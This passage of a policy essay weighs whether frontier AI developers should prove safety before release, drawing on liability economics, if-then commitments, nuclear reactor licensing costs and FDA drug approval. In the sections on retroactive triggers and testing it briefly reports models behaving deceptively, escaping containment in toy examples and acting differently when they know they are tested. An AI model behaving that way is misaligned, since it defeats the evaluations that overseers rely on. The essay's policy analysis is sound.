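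The last argument is that developers who themselves warn of catastrophe have weak grounds for insisting that the state prove the danger first. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Common Dreams, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft share prospectus. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

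These statements shouldn't count for too much, and other evidence is needed to show whether the danger is real. Lawyers fill prospectuses with risks to protect against investor lawsuits, and if Andreessen's theory is right, leading firms have a motive to exaggerate the danger. Amodei's figure covers AI as a whole, not any one model. Still, the statements make it hard for these companies to say that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

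### Shavell's test and the limits of liability

Many supporters of permissionless innovation would answer that liability already gives developers enough reason to prevent harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) worked out when it does by comparing liability with safety regulation on four points: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

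Liability works well in the simplest case. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the total of precautions and expected harm. A firm that must pay for all the harm faces the same sum, so it chooses the right amount of care even if no official knows what that amount is. But if the firm's assets *A* are smaller than *h*, it can lose only *A*, so it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* and spends too little on care. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem and stressed that it affects firms as well as individuals (*The Judgment Proof Problem*, 1986).

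Suppose a developer's new model has a 1 per cent chance of enabling an epidemic that would do $10 trillion of damage. Safeguards costing $30 billion would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $50 billion, so society should want them. But if the developer is worth $2 trillion, close to the valuation that Common Dreams reports for Anthropic, it can't pay more than that in damages. The safeguards would therefore reduce its expected payments by only $10 billion, or 0.5 per cent of $2 trillion. Since that is less than the safeguards cost, a developer that cares only about money will leave them out.

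Even $2 trillion is probably much more than victims could collect. A company's valuation depends on its expected profits, and those might disappear after such an epidemic. Anthropic has also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 per cent of which it can't cancel, so its suppliers would also have claims on the same assets. If victims could collect $100 billion, the safeguards would save the developer only $500 million in expected payments.

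A negligence rule, under which the developer pays only if it took too little care, would help somewhat. The developer could escape all liability by installing the safeguards, but that would save it 1 per cent of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, which is less than the safeguards cost. A court would also have to decide how much care to require for a kind of model that nobody had built before. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, adds that negligence rules do little to discourage a careful firm from engaging in a dangerous activity too often, and that courts struggle to include research and development in the standard of care.

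The calculation leaves out conscience, reputation and the fact that a developer's staff would face the same epidemic. Many developers would pay for the safeguards anyway. But Bengio and colleagues worry that competition will push companies to cut corners, and if it does, the risk will depend most on the least careful developer.

Liability deters developers even less when they are likely to escape a lawsuit. If a terrorist gets help from several models, or from one whose files anybody can download, victims may never be able to prove which developer contributed. The standard remedy is to raise damages, so that a firm held liable only half the time pays double. This does nothing when the firm couldn't pay the original amount. Tracing the cause is easier when a model runs on its developer's servers and leaves records.

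Shavell's other two points are more favourable to liability. When firms know more than officials, liability lets them use what they know, while a regulator may demand the wrong precautions. The developer's superior knowledge is therefore a reason for liability as well as for putting the burden of proof on the developer. A safety case is meant to get around this conflict by making the developer give the regulator what it knows. Liability also costs nothing to administer until somebody has been harmed, although Shavell cites estimates that administering it then costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Regulating a handful of frontier developers should still cost far less than regulating every company that uses AI.

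The test therefore favours different approaches for different harms. If a hospital program gives bad advice, patients can often trace the harm and the developer can pay, so liability can handle many of these cases, as Narayanan and Kapoor want. Catastrophes call more for regulation in advance, because the developer would be unable to pay for the damage and the cause would be difficult to trace. A developer can be subject to both liability and regulation, and Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that using the two together is generally better than relying on either alone.

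Regulation in advance can take forms other than prior approval. Shavell's remedies for the judgment-proof problem include minimum asset requirements and criminal penalties as well as safety rules. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on their assessments. An insurer that refused cover would in effect be refusing approval. But insurers can go bankrupt too, and no policy could pay for the worst outcomes, so insurance suits large accidents better than global ones.

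### Would earlier inventions have passed?

A common objection to requiring developers to show safety first is that every important technology would have failed such a test. Nobody could have shown in advance that electricity, cars or the internet were safe, and a society that had insisted on proof would be much poorer.

Most of these advocates want the test to apply only to a minority of AI systems, not to technology in general. Wasil and colleagues limit theirs to highly capable systems that pose risks to society as a whole, such as models that make it substantially easier to obtain weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and colleagues want to concentrate on the few most powerful systems and exempt small, predictable models and low-risk academic research. They add that it is easier to show that a model is safe when its abilities are limited, so the burden should be light for such models and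 grow with capability. Miotti and Wasil would draw the line at an amount of computing power, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* covers only superintelligence.

The content of the test matters as much as its scope. The inventor of the light bulb could have passed a test that required him to show only that his invention was very unlikely to kill millions of people at once. The reply is much less convincing for the milder harms in *Affirmative safety*. The inventor of the power loom couldn't have shown that the chance of an economic shock was below 1 in 1,000, and the printing press would have failed a test for misinformation. To avoid the objection, a burden of proof would have to cover only mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control.

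Russell's proposal is more open to criticism because he wants all AI systems to meet his basic requirements before deployment. A small company can probably show that its chatbot doesn't copy itself, but it would be much harder to show that the chatbot will never make a false and damaging claim about a real person. Failing to show this would keep the product off the market, even though courts already know how to handle that harm.

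Limiting the rule to dangerous models also means someone must identify them before the developer has produced its evidence. If officials rely on capability tests, a model could escape the burden because the tests missed something, which is the problem Wasil started with. A computing threshold avoids this because officials can apply it before training begins. But it would cover some harmless models, and it would miss dangerous ones as developers learned to achieve the same capabilities with less computing power.

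## The case for free technology in general and an exception for frontier AI

Some people who want special rules for frontier AI would also abolish many of the rules on other technologies. *Ninety-five theses on AI* argues that the best policy probably combines "targeted regulation with comprehensive deregulation across most sectors". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind several AI companies' safety policies, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he isn't generally suspicious of technology. He wishes governments treated many heavily regulated technologies as freely as they treat AI, but he rates humanity's handling of AI at close to 0 out of 10.

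### From audits to an international halt

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, writes in *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), "I oppose literally almost all AI regulation." He rejects rules on algorithmic discrimination and misinformation, opposes pauses and bans, and doubts that AI will kill everyone. He makes one exception, for catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants. Like Shavell, he argues that companies have little financial reason to prevent harms far larger than they could pay for.

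Ball's most unusual reason is that he expects security agencies to try to take control of models and keep them from the public once the models can serve as weapons. He therefore thinks people who distrust the state should define a narrow role for it before it takes on a larger one.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model Mythos from general release because of its hacking abilities. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, responded that "AI really is different". He wants developers to disclose how they handle the most serious risks, government specialists to test models for national security dangers, and private organisations to inspect the largest developers and check their claims. He opposes a licensing body like the FDA because no single agency could understand so many kinds of risk, and because both the industry and its opponents would pressure it. Under his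 plan, developers would supply more evidence but could still release their models by default.

An earlier proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), made certification by private bodies voluntary. Developers who opted in would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This is risky because if the certifier were lax, the public would lose the deterrent effect of liability and get little in return. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses.

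Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, wrote his essay "My techno-optimism" in response to a manifesto by Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin argues that delaying technology does great harm, but that AI differs fundamentally from other technologies and deserves unusual care. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he distinguished his view from both anti-technology and accelerationist views. He sees several paths ahead, some good and some bad, and wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines and secure software. His proposal affects which technologies people build first more than who bears the burden of proof.

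Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants far fewer restrictions on housing, energy and medicine, would go further than Ball. In *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (2026), he supports requiring permission to release the largest models if formal procedures make the system hard to abuse. He wrote this after the White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos. That decision followed no formal procedure, and he feared that improvised control would favour firms with political connections. He admits that even a good system would slow the spread of benefits and give customers a reason to avoid American models. He and Ball had earlier disagreed over a bill that imposed extra requirements on developers who couldn't make a "positive safety determination" before training. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball objected that many of these requirements would be time-consuming.

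Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, also starts from libertarian principles. He writes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that if a product endangers only customers who know the risk, that is normally between them and the company. If it harms people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, as he believes superintelligence would, countries need a treaty. He and his colleague Nate Soares want an international halt, with the specialised chips for large AI models gathered in a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. States would use force to uphold the halt if diplomacy failed.

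Like Wildavsky, Yudkowsky thinks engineers learn by trial and error. He reaches the opposite conclusion because he expects the first serious failure to control a superintelligence to kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. Soares also argues from property rights that a company that endangers other people's lives should have to compensate them. Nobody could collect after an extinction, so the company would have to pay in advance. He thinks the price would be so high that reckless developers would have to stop.

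### The argument they share

These writers differ on almost every detail, but their arguments have roughly the same structure:

1. Governments have often restricted technologies too much, and people have lost large benefits as a result.
2. Those restrictions were mistakes largely because people could have recovered from the harms they prevented, by compensating victims and by fixing or withdrawing the product.
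3. The presumption in favour of letting a technology proceed depends on people being able to recover from mistakes.
4. Frontier AI could cause harms from which people couldn't recover.
5. The usual presumption therefore doesn't carry over to frontier AI.

Wildavsky and Thierer already accept something close to the third premise, so most of the disagreement is about the fourth, which Ball and Yudkowsky interpret differently. Ball means damage that no company could pay for but that society would survive and could rebuild from, while Yudkowsky means extinction. Ball's version is easier to believe, but it supports weaker measures, because a country that survives a terrible cyberattack can change its laws afterwards.

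The word "could" also makes the fourth premise too easy to satisfy, since someone can imagine an irreversible disaster from almost any technology. The argument needs a probability high enough to matter. Asterisk's *The EA-Progress Studies War Is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue* reports that many people in the progress movement, which campaigns for faster scientific and economic growth, refuse to estimate that probability because too much is unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse for much the same reason. They all still have to decide what should happen while the probability is unknown.

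Even if all four premises are true, the argument only removes the presumption against regulating frontier AI. It doesn't establish that developers must prove safety, so people who accept it can support anything from Ball's audits to Yudkowsky's halt. To defend a particular rule, they also need to show that it would reduce the danger enough to justify what people would lose.

### Other technologies that people called exceptional

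Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops also thought those technologies were exceptional. *The Enemies of Progress* describes "false and baseless moral panics around factory machines, nuclear energy, and GMOs" and argues that fear of AI repeats the pattern. Feeling sure that a technology is exceptional is poor evidence that it is, if people who are wrong feel just as sure as people who are right.

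The pattern doesn't prove that exceptions are never justified, though. *The techno-optimist's fallacy* grants that nuclear regulators may be too strict but points out that nobody can buy a tactical nuclear weapon in a store. Almost everyone accepts exceptions for some technologies, so supporters of an exception for AI need criteria that people could have applied to earlier technologies before knowing how they turned out.

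The argument most naturally supports judging a technology by three criteria: whether one failure could hurt many people who never chose to use it, whether anyone could undo the harm or withdraw the technology, and whether experts can describe how the harm would happen and test parts of that account. Restrictions also need something regulators can control. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares four earlier technologies on features that affect whether governance works. The table below shows Vermeer's ratings, with a column for AI that summarises his discussion.

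| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety or security risks** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but experts disagree about their size |
| **Both civilian and military uses** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **High barriers to developing it** | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No | Yes, but they could fall |
| **Physical assets to control** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not model files |

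Nuclear weapons clearly meet the criteria. Their effects were known, no one can undo an explosion, and making them requires material that inspectors can track. President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa later gave them up. Power reactors are a weaker case. An accident can hurt bystanders and contaminate land for decades, but operators can shut down similar reactors while investigators find the cause. People feared both technologies, but the criteria would have supported strict control of weapons material and only ordinary safety rules for reactors.

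They would also have cleared the Internet, which, as Vermeer notes, posed no obvious danger to human safety or national security at first. Serious risks appeared later, when people connected it to critical infrastructure. An advance check can therefore miss dangers that come from how people later use a technology.

Encryption shows that a real danger isn't enough to justify restrictions. American officials had good reason to fear that strong encryption would stop them from reading foreign messages, so they restricted its export for about two decades. Determined users got it anyway, because software and mathematical knowledge are easy to copy. American firms lost sales to foreign competitors, and deliberately weakened standards left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. A rule against publishing AI model files could fail in the same way if dangerous models became cheap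 to make on ordinary computers.

Genetic engineering is the hardest case for the criteria. In the early 1970s, biologists worried that modified microbes might spread and cause cancer. The mechanism was plausible, and nobody can recall a microbe once it is multiplying in the wild, so the criteria would have supported an exception. The scientists made one themselves by pausing some experiments. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the research with restrictions. No cancer epidemic followed. If the alarm was false, the pause did little harm, because it covered only certain experiments and ended once researchers had agreed on precautions. The criteria will sometimes flag a safe technology, so the scope and duration of an exception matter as much as the decision to make it.

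AI meets some of these criteria better than others. A cyberattack or an epidemic could hurt people who never used the model, and nobody can withdraw a model whose files are public. Vermeer found in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of those for nuclear war. Mythos has since made the danger of cyberattacks more concrete, and Ball notes that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined Anthropic's effort to fix the weaknesses Mythos found. The most drastic remedy depends on Yudkowsky's scenario, which is the hardest to test in advance because he argues that methods that control weaker systems may fail on a superintelligence.

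Vermeer also doubts that a moratorium on AI could succeed without agreement on the risks. The 1975 meeting involved a fairly small community that agreed the dangers were real, while AI researchers don't agree and have far more money at stake. AI's novelty, which makes it seem to need special rules, also makes good rules harder to write. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock say that regulating AI well will probably be even harder than regulating earlier emerging technologies.

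### If-then commitments

Agreement about the danger could come too late, but acting without it could repeat past mistakes. Karnofsky proposed a way around this in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or regulator commits in advance to requiring certain safeguards if a model has a particular dangerous capability, and to delaying development or release if necessary until they are in place. People who think the capability is imminent can expect protection soon, while those who think it will never arrive can expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

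His main example is a model that could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The commitment takes effect if the model would give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per cent. The developer may then release the model only if determined users reliably fail to get such help from it, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. If the developer can't do both, it shouldn't release the model or even keep it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) later proposed six capabilities that might justify such commitments.

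A developer can go ahead with a model by default unless the model has reached the trigger, in which case the developer must first show that its safeguards work. But somebody still has to establish whether a model has reached the trigger. The ideal experiment would give some novices the model and others only ordinary resources, then see who could build a weapon, but it would be far too dangerous to run. Evaluators can substitute harmless tasks or, more cheaply, ask the model questions about biology. A model that does badly on an easy test probably can't replace an expert, so its developer can easily show that it is below the trigger. Once models pass the easy tests, the developer needs slower and more expensive evidence, and the dispute over who bears the burden of proof returns, now limited to whether a model has reached the trigger.

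Karnofsky agrees with Bengio and colleagues that tests probably can't rule out a dangerous capability, since better prompting, further training or new tools may reveal it later. He therefore suggests making safeguards compulsory when a model gets close to the trigger. This buffer may have to be large. Suppose safeguards take nine months to build, evaluators test every three months, and their tests lag four months behind what a model can do. The warning must then come sixteen months before the danger. If capability on some scale doubles every four months, it will double four times in that period, so the commitment has to take effect when models are at one sixteenth of the dangerous level. Mowshowitz says that with exponential growth, the only choices are "too early or too late", and sceptics will think one sixteenth is absurdly early.

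People may also see the warning and carry on. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes triggers that somebody might have written in 2020, such as a model behaving deceptively, escaping containment in a toy example or showing some ability to act as an agent. Models have since done or nearly done all of these things, and the paper concludes that companies should pause. But companies hadn't promised to stop at those points, and "some degree of agentic capabilities" would have covered many useful products. The example is at least as much evidence that good triggers are hard to choose years ahead as it is that companies ignore danger.

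Companies that do make commitments may abandon them under pressure. Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop firms from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he thinks regulation will eventually be necessary. He also suggests an escape clause that would release a developer if a rival without such commitments was close to building a more capable model. The clause would keep careful developers from falling behind, but it would also let them drop their safeguards during a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

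If-then commitments work best for capabilities that evaluators can measure, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Karnofsky thinks they fit poorly with harms that build up through many small incidents. A model might also never set off the trigger if it behaves differently during testing, as Wasil feared. Yudkowsky points out that the latest models can usually tell when someone is testing them.

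## What strict rules cost in nuclear power, medicines and data protection

If strict rules have done harm in other industries, the lesson for AI depends on whether the harm came from the duty to prove safety, from a standard of proof that was too high or kept rising, or from delay and litigation.

Economists measure the cost of a rule by comparing what happened under it with what they estimate would have happened without it, and that estimate is usually the weakest part of the study.

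### How a reactor gets its licence

Nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so a plant cannot operate if the agency does nothing. The applicant has to satisfy the agency that the plant will adequately protect the public. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the two main procedures. In the older one, a company gets a permit to build and later applies for a licence to operate, so it can spend billions of dollars before knowing whether it will be allowed to run the plant. The newer one combines the two decisions. Opponents can ask for a hearing in either procedure.

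Radiation rules limit the dose a person may receive from a nuclear plant to 5,000 millirems a year for workers and 100 for members of the public. Operators must also keep doses below those limits "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This duty is open-ended, so an operator far below the legal limit may still have to explain why it didn't go lower. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that ALARA has been part of American practice for 50 years.

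ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, under which the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. A common estimate puts the extra risk of a fatal cancer at about 0.05 per sievert, or 100,000 millirems. If more shielding spared a hundred workers 100 millirems each per year, it would prevent 100 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.005 deaths a year, or one death every two hundred years. If the shielding cost $1 million a year, each death prevented would cost $200 million, while American agencies typically value preventing a death at around $10 million. At $50,000 a year, the cost per death prevented would be $10 million, and the shielding would be roughly worth having.

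ALARA gives sensible answers in both cases as long as somebody decides how much spending is "reasonable", but critics say regulators haven't. Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026) argues that the principle has in practice meant as low as possible. It cites researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory, who say that studies have generally found no statistically significant harm below 10,000 millirems delivered slowly. The researchers would set fixed annual limits of 5,000 millirems for workers and 500 for the public. The limit for workers is already 5,000, so for them the proposal would just remove the duty to go lower.

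A failure to find harm at low doses is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. On the linear model, 10,000 millirems would raise a person's risk of dying of cancer by half a percentage point, from roughly 20 per cent. A simple comparison would need about 100,000 exposed and 100,000 unexposed people to detect that increase reliably. Because the industry can't show that small doses are harmless and its critics can't directly show harm, the rule depends on which side has the burden of proof.

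### Why American reactors became so expensive

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. Construction costs per unit of capacity more than doubled with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity. Builders usually expect costs to fall as they gain experience building the same thing. But costs rose even within each of the four standard designs that utilities had built most, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest.

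They then went through 61 categories of cost for one standard design between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, which are mostly services such as engineering, purchasing and supervision rather than the materials, labour and equipment that go into the plant itself, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase. According to the government database behind the figures, new safety rules and builders' hurried reactions to them caused much redesign and rework. The database also lists poor planning and low morale as causes, but not how much each factor contributed, so the 72 per cent isn't a measure of regulation's share.

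To estimate the effect of regulation more directly, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete that should hold in radioactive material during an accident. For each material, their model makes the cost

*V*(*fp* + *w*/*v*),

where *V* is the volume of the structure, *f* the fraction of it that the material fills, *p* the material's price, *w* the hourly wage and *v* the volume that a worker installs in an hour. If workers install half as much per hour, the labour cost of each cubic metre doubles. That is about what happened with concrete between 1976 and 1987, although the design of the building didn't change.

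The researchers then assigned each change to a likely cause. They attributed about 30 per cent of the rise in the containment building's cost between 1976 and 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on site. Roughly another 30 per cent came from research and design, chiefly a newer cooling system that needed a much thicker steel shell. Other declines in productivity caused the remaining 40 per cent or so. In a survey of workers at six plants, missing tools and materials accounted for 27 per cent of unproductive time, most of which can hardly be blamed on a regulator.

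The 30 per cent is a rough figure because the researchers assigned the causes by engineering judgement, backed by patents and journal papers. They had no identical plant built without inspectors for comparison. Regulation's full share could be larger, since engineers designed the new cooling system partly for safety and constant rule changes may have damaged morale. The figure also covers only the containment building, whose direct costs were 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total, so it doesn't show that regulation caused 30 per cent of the rise for whole plants.

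International comparisons help to separate cost problems specific to the United States from those inherent in nuclear power. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 per cent of all reactors ever built. Costs rose much more slowly in many of the other countries than in the United States, and in some periods they fell. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive, but they did not calculate what share of the cost changes regulation caused.

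In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) accused Lovering and colleagues of choosing data selectively and ignoring problems with the French figures. Their other main objection, which matters more for regulation, was that Lovering and colleagues used overnight costs. These exclude interest, as if the plant were built in one night. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion before interest, spent in equal yearly instalments, and the interest rate is 8 per cent. The total with interest is about $5.9 billion if construction takes five years and about $7.9 billion if it takes twelve. The overnight cost is $5 billion in both cases, so it omits the $2 billion added by the delay.

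After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, construction times and costs jumped for American plants already under construction, about a third of the country's nuclear fleet, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, which one of Lovering's co-authors wrote. Eash-Gates and colleagues also found a sharp drop in productivity between 1979 and 1980, but they note that costs were already rising before the accident.

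Builders in the other countries also needed official approval before they could operate a reactor. If the burden of proof alone made reactors expensive, costs should have risen in all of these countries much as they did in America. The comparison is imperfect because countries such as France also had large state-owned utilities that ordered many similar plants. Even so, it suggests that something besides the licence requirement contributed to America's rising costs.

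### Where the 2025 licensing reform stands

The American government is trying to reduce these costs. On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives deadlines of nine months for proposals and 18 months, or 23 November 2026, for final rules. In March 2026 officials said they were on target (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By September the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). The overhaul is meant to let the NRC approve new reactors within 18 months.

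The NRC has finished several parts. Since March 2026 it has offered a third, optional route to a licence, called Part 53. Part 53 relies more on calculated accident probabilities and doesn't use the term ALARA (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). In October the agency agreed to let companies reuse test results from reactors they had demonstrated for the energy and defence departments. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* explains that companies must still show that the commercial plant meets the NRC's requirements and describe how it differs from the one they tested.

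Other changes aim to reduce delay. On 3 November the NRC published new rules for contested licence hearings, which set a schedule of about 18 months for the most complex cases and give presiding officers deadlines for their decisions. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls them the most significant changes to the agency's procedures since 2004. Two weeks later the NRC narrowed the role of its expert committee on reactor safety, which will no longer have to review licence renewals. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the change takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections first. Congress passed a broader permitting bill on 1 December and sent it to the president. It imposes deadlines on environmental reviews and 150-day limits on court challenges, according to Greenberg Traurig's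 *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026).

The two largest rules are late. As of September, the NRC planned to finish the radiation rule on 17 February 2027 and the main licensing rule, a 553-page package of 17 reforms, on 26 February, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

The radiation proposal has disappointed both sides. It would replace ALARA with a graded approach, in which operators take stricter precautions as doses approach the limits. Trump had ordered the NRC to consider a dose below which radiation counts as safe. The agency said the science didn't support one and kept the linear model, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, agrees with the agency about the science but objects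 that dropping ALARA would expose people to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money", as quoted in The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026).

The NRC expects the radiation rule to save the industry $9.53 million a year, which Reason describes as pitifully little. That is roughly $100,000 for each of about 95 operating reactors. Either the agency has changed the wording more than the practice, or ALARA costs existing plants less than its critics believe. Nieh expects new designs to benefit more, because their builders could decide on shielding with a clearer idea of what the agency will accept.

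The NRC also needs enough reviewers to meet shorter deadlines. It is losing staff at an unusually high rate, and one of its commissioners told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* (2026). If too few reviewers remain, the agency will miss its deadlines or examine applications less carefully.

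The reform has left the burden of proof on the applicant. Even an administration that wants to quadruple nuclear power has mostly tried to change the standard and reduce the delays. The cost studies support that choice, though not conclusively. Much of the avoidable cost in America seems to have come from a standard that kept changing during construction, and from the delays that followed. The burden of proof made those problems worse, because the builder had to wait and pay interest until it satisfied the latest rules.

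### Closing reactors that were already running

After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, Germany immediately shut almost half of its reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated how the electricity system would have operated if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost power. They put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) gives 1,100 extra deaths a year.

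Their estimate fell considerably before publication. In the journal version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) give a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution. The 1,100 deaths come from the earlier, higher estimate, so they shouldn't be quoted alongside the later range. Their main conclusion is still that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think that the benefits of closing the reactors exceeded the costs.

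The result depends on what replaced the reactors. A country that built enough wind and solar power before closing them would have had far fewer extra deaths. The result also depends on how researchers value a death and how they estimate the chance of a rare accident, since a long record without a disaster gives limited information about that chance.

This is a clear case of the mistake Sunstein warned about, in which people who worry about one risk overlook the risk of the alternative. But it has little to do with who bore the burden of proof. The operators had already shown enough to get their licences, and better evidence wouldn't have kept their plants open. The plants closed because of a political decision to accept no further risk from nuclear power, which amounts to a standard that no reactor could meet.

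### The duty to prove that a drug works

American drug makers have had to give the government evidence of safety since 1938. At first, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after it applied, unless the FDA objected. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress kept the burden of proof on companies and required them to show effectiveness as well, using well-controlled studies. Companies also had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it, and the agency gained control over trials in people.

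The best-known attempt to measure the effect is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced an average of about 40 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, and predicted that without the law it would have stayed near 40. He then used sales to estimate how much patients gained from new drugs. He concluded that they had lost far more from missing good drugs than they had saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the net effect was like a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

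His critics attacked both steps. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, so part of the decline may have had another cause, such as companies running out of easy discoveries. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins argued in a 1975 comment that sales are a poor measure of a drug's value. If doctors can't tell whether a drug works, their prescribing it doesn't show that it helps anyone. Their objection is serious because the law existed to deal with doctors' lack of good information.

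Later evidence suggests that useless drugs were common. The FDA had experts review about 3,400 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and eventually classed roughly 1,050 as ineffective. Some of these sold very little, so the review doesn't show how much money patients had wasted. But it suggests the benefits of the 1962 law were larger than Peltzman thought.

Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) addressed the other objection by comparing the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs more lightly in the 1960s. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America during the decade and about threefold in Britain. If America's figure would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, American rules roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. Britain also introduced safety reviews in the 1960s, so the comparison may understate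 the effect of regulation. The two industries also differed in other ways.

Together these studies make it likely that the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs, though by less than Peltzman's simple comparison suggests. They can't show whether patients were worse off overall. The loss came from the higher standard and the time spent meeting it and waiting for an answer. A shift in the burden of proof wasn't the cause, because drug companies had already carried that burden for 24 years.

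### Different diseases, different standards

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked how high the standard for approving drugs should be. A useless drug sometimes does well in a trial by luck, and by convention companies design their trials so that the chance of this is no more than 2.5 per cent. For a trial of a given size, a lower limit means that regulators approve fewer useless drugs but reject more good ones.

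They searched for the threshold and trial size that minimised the expected harm to patients, using American data on the death and disability each disease causes. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly on average, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. The usual 2.5 per cent is therefore about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

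If companies tested a hundred useless drugs for pancreatic cancer, the conventional threshold would let through two or three, and the new one would let through about 25. Patients would take many drugs that only caused side effects. Isakov and colleagues accept this because a patient who is likely to die soon has less to lose from a useless drug and much more to lose from missing a good one.

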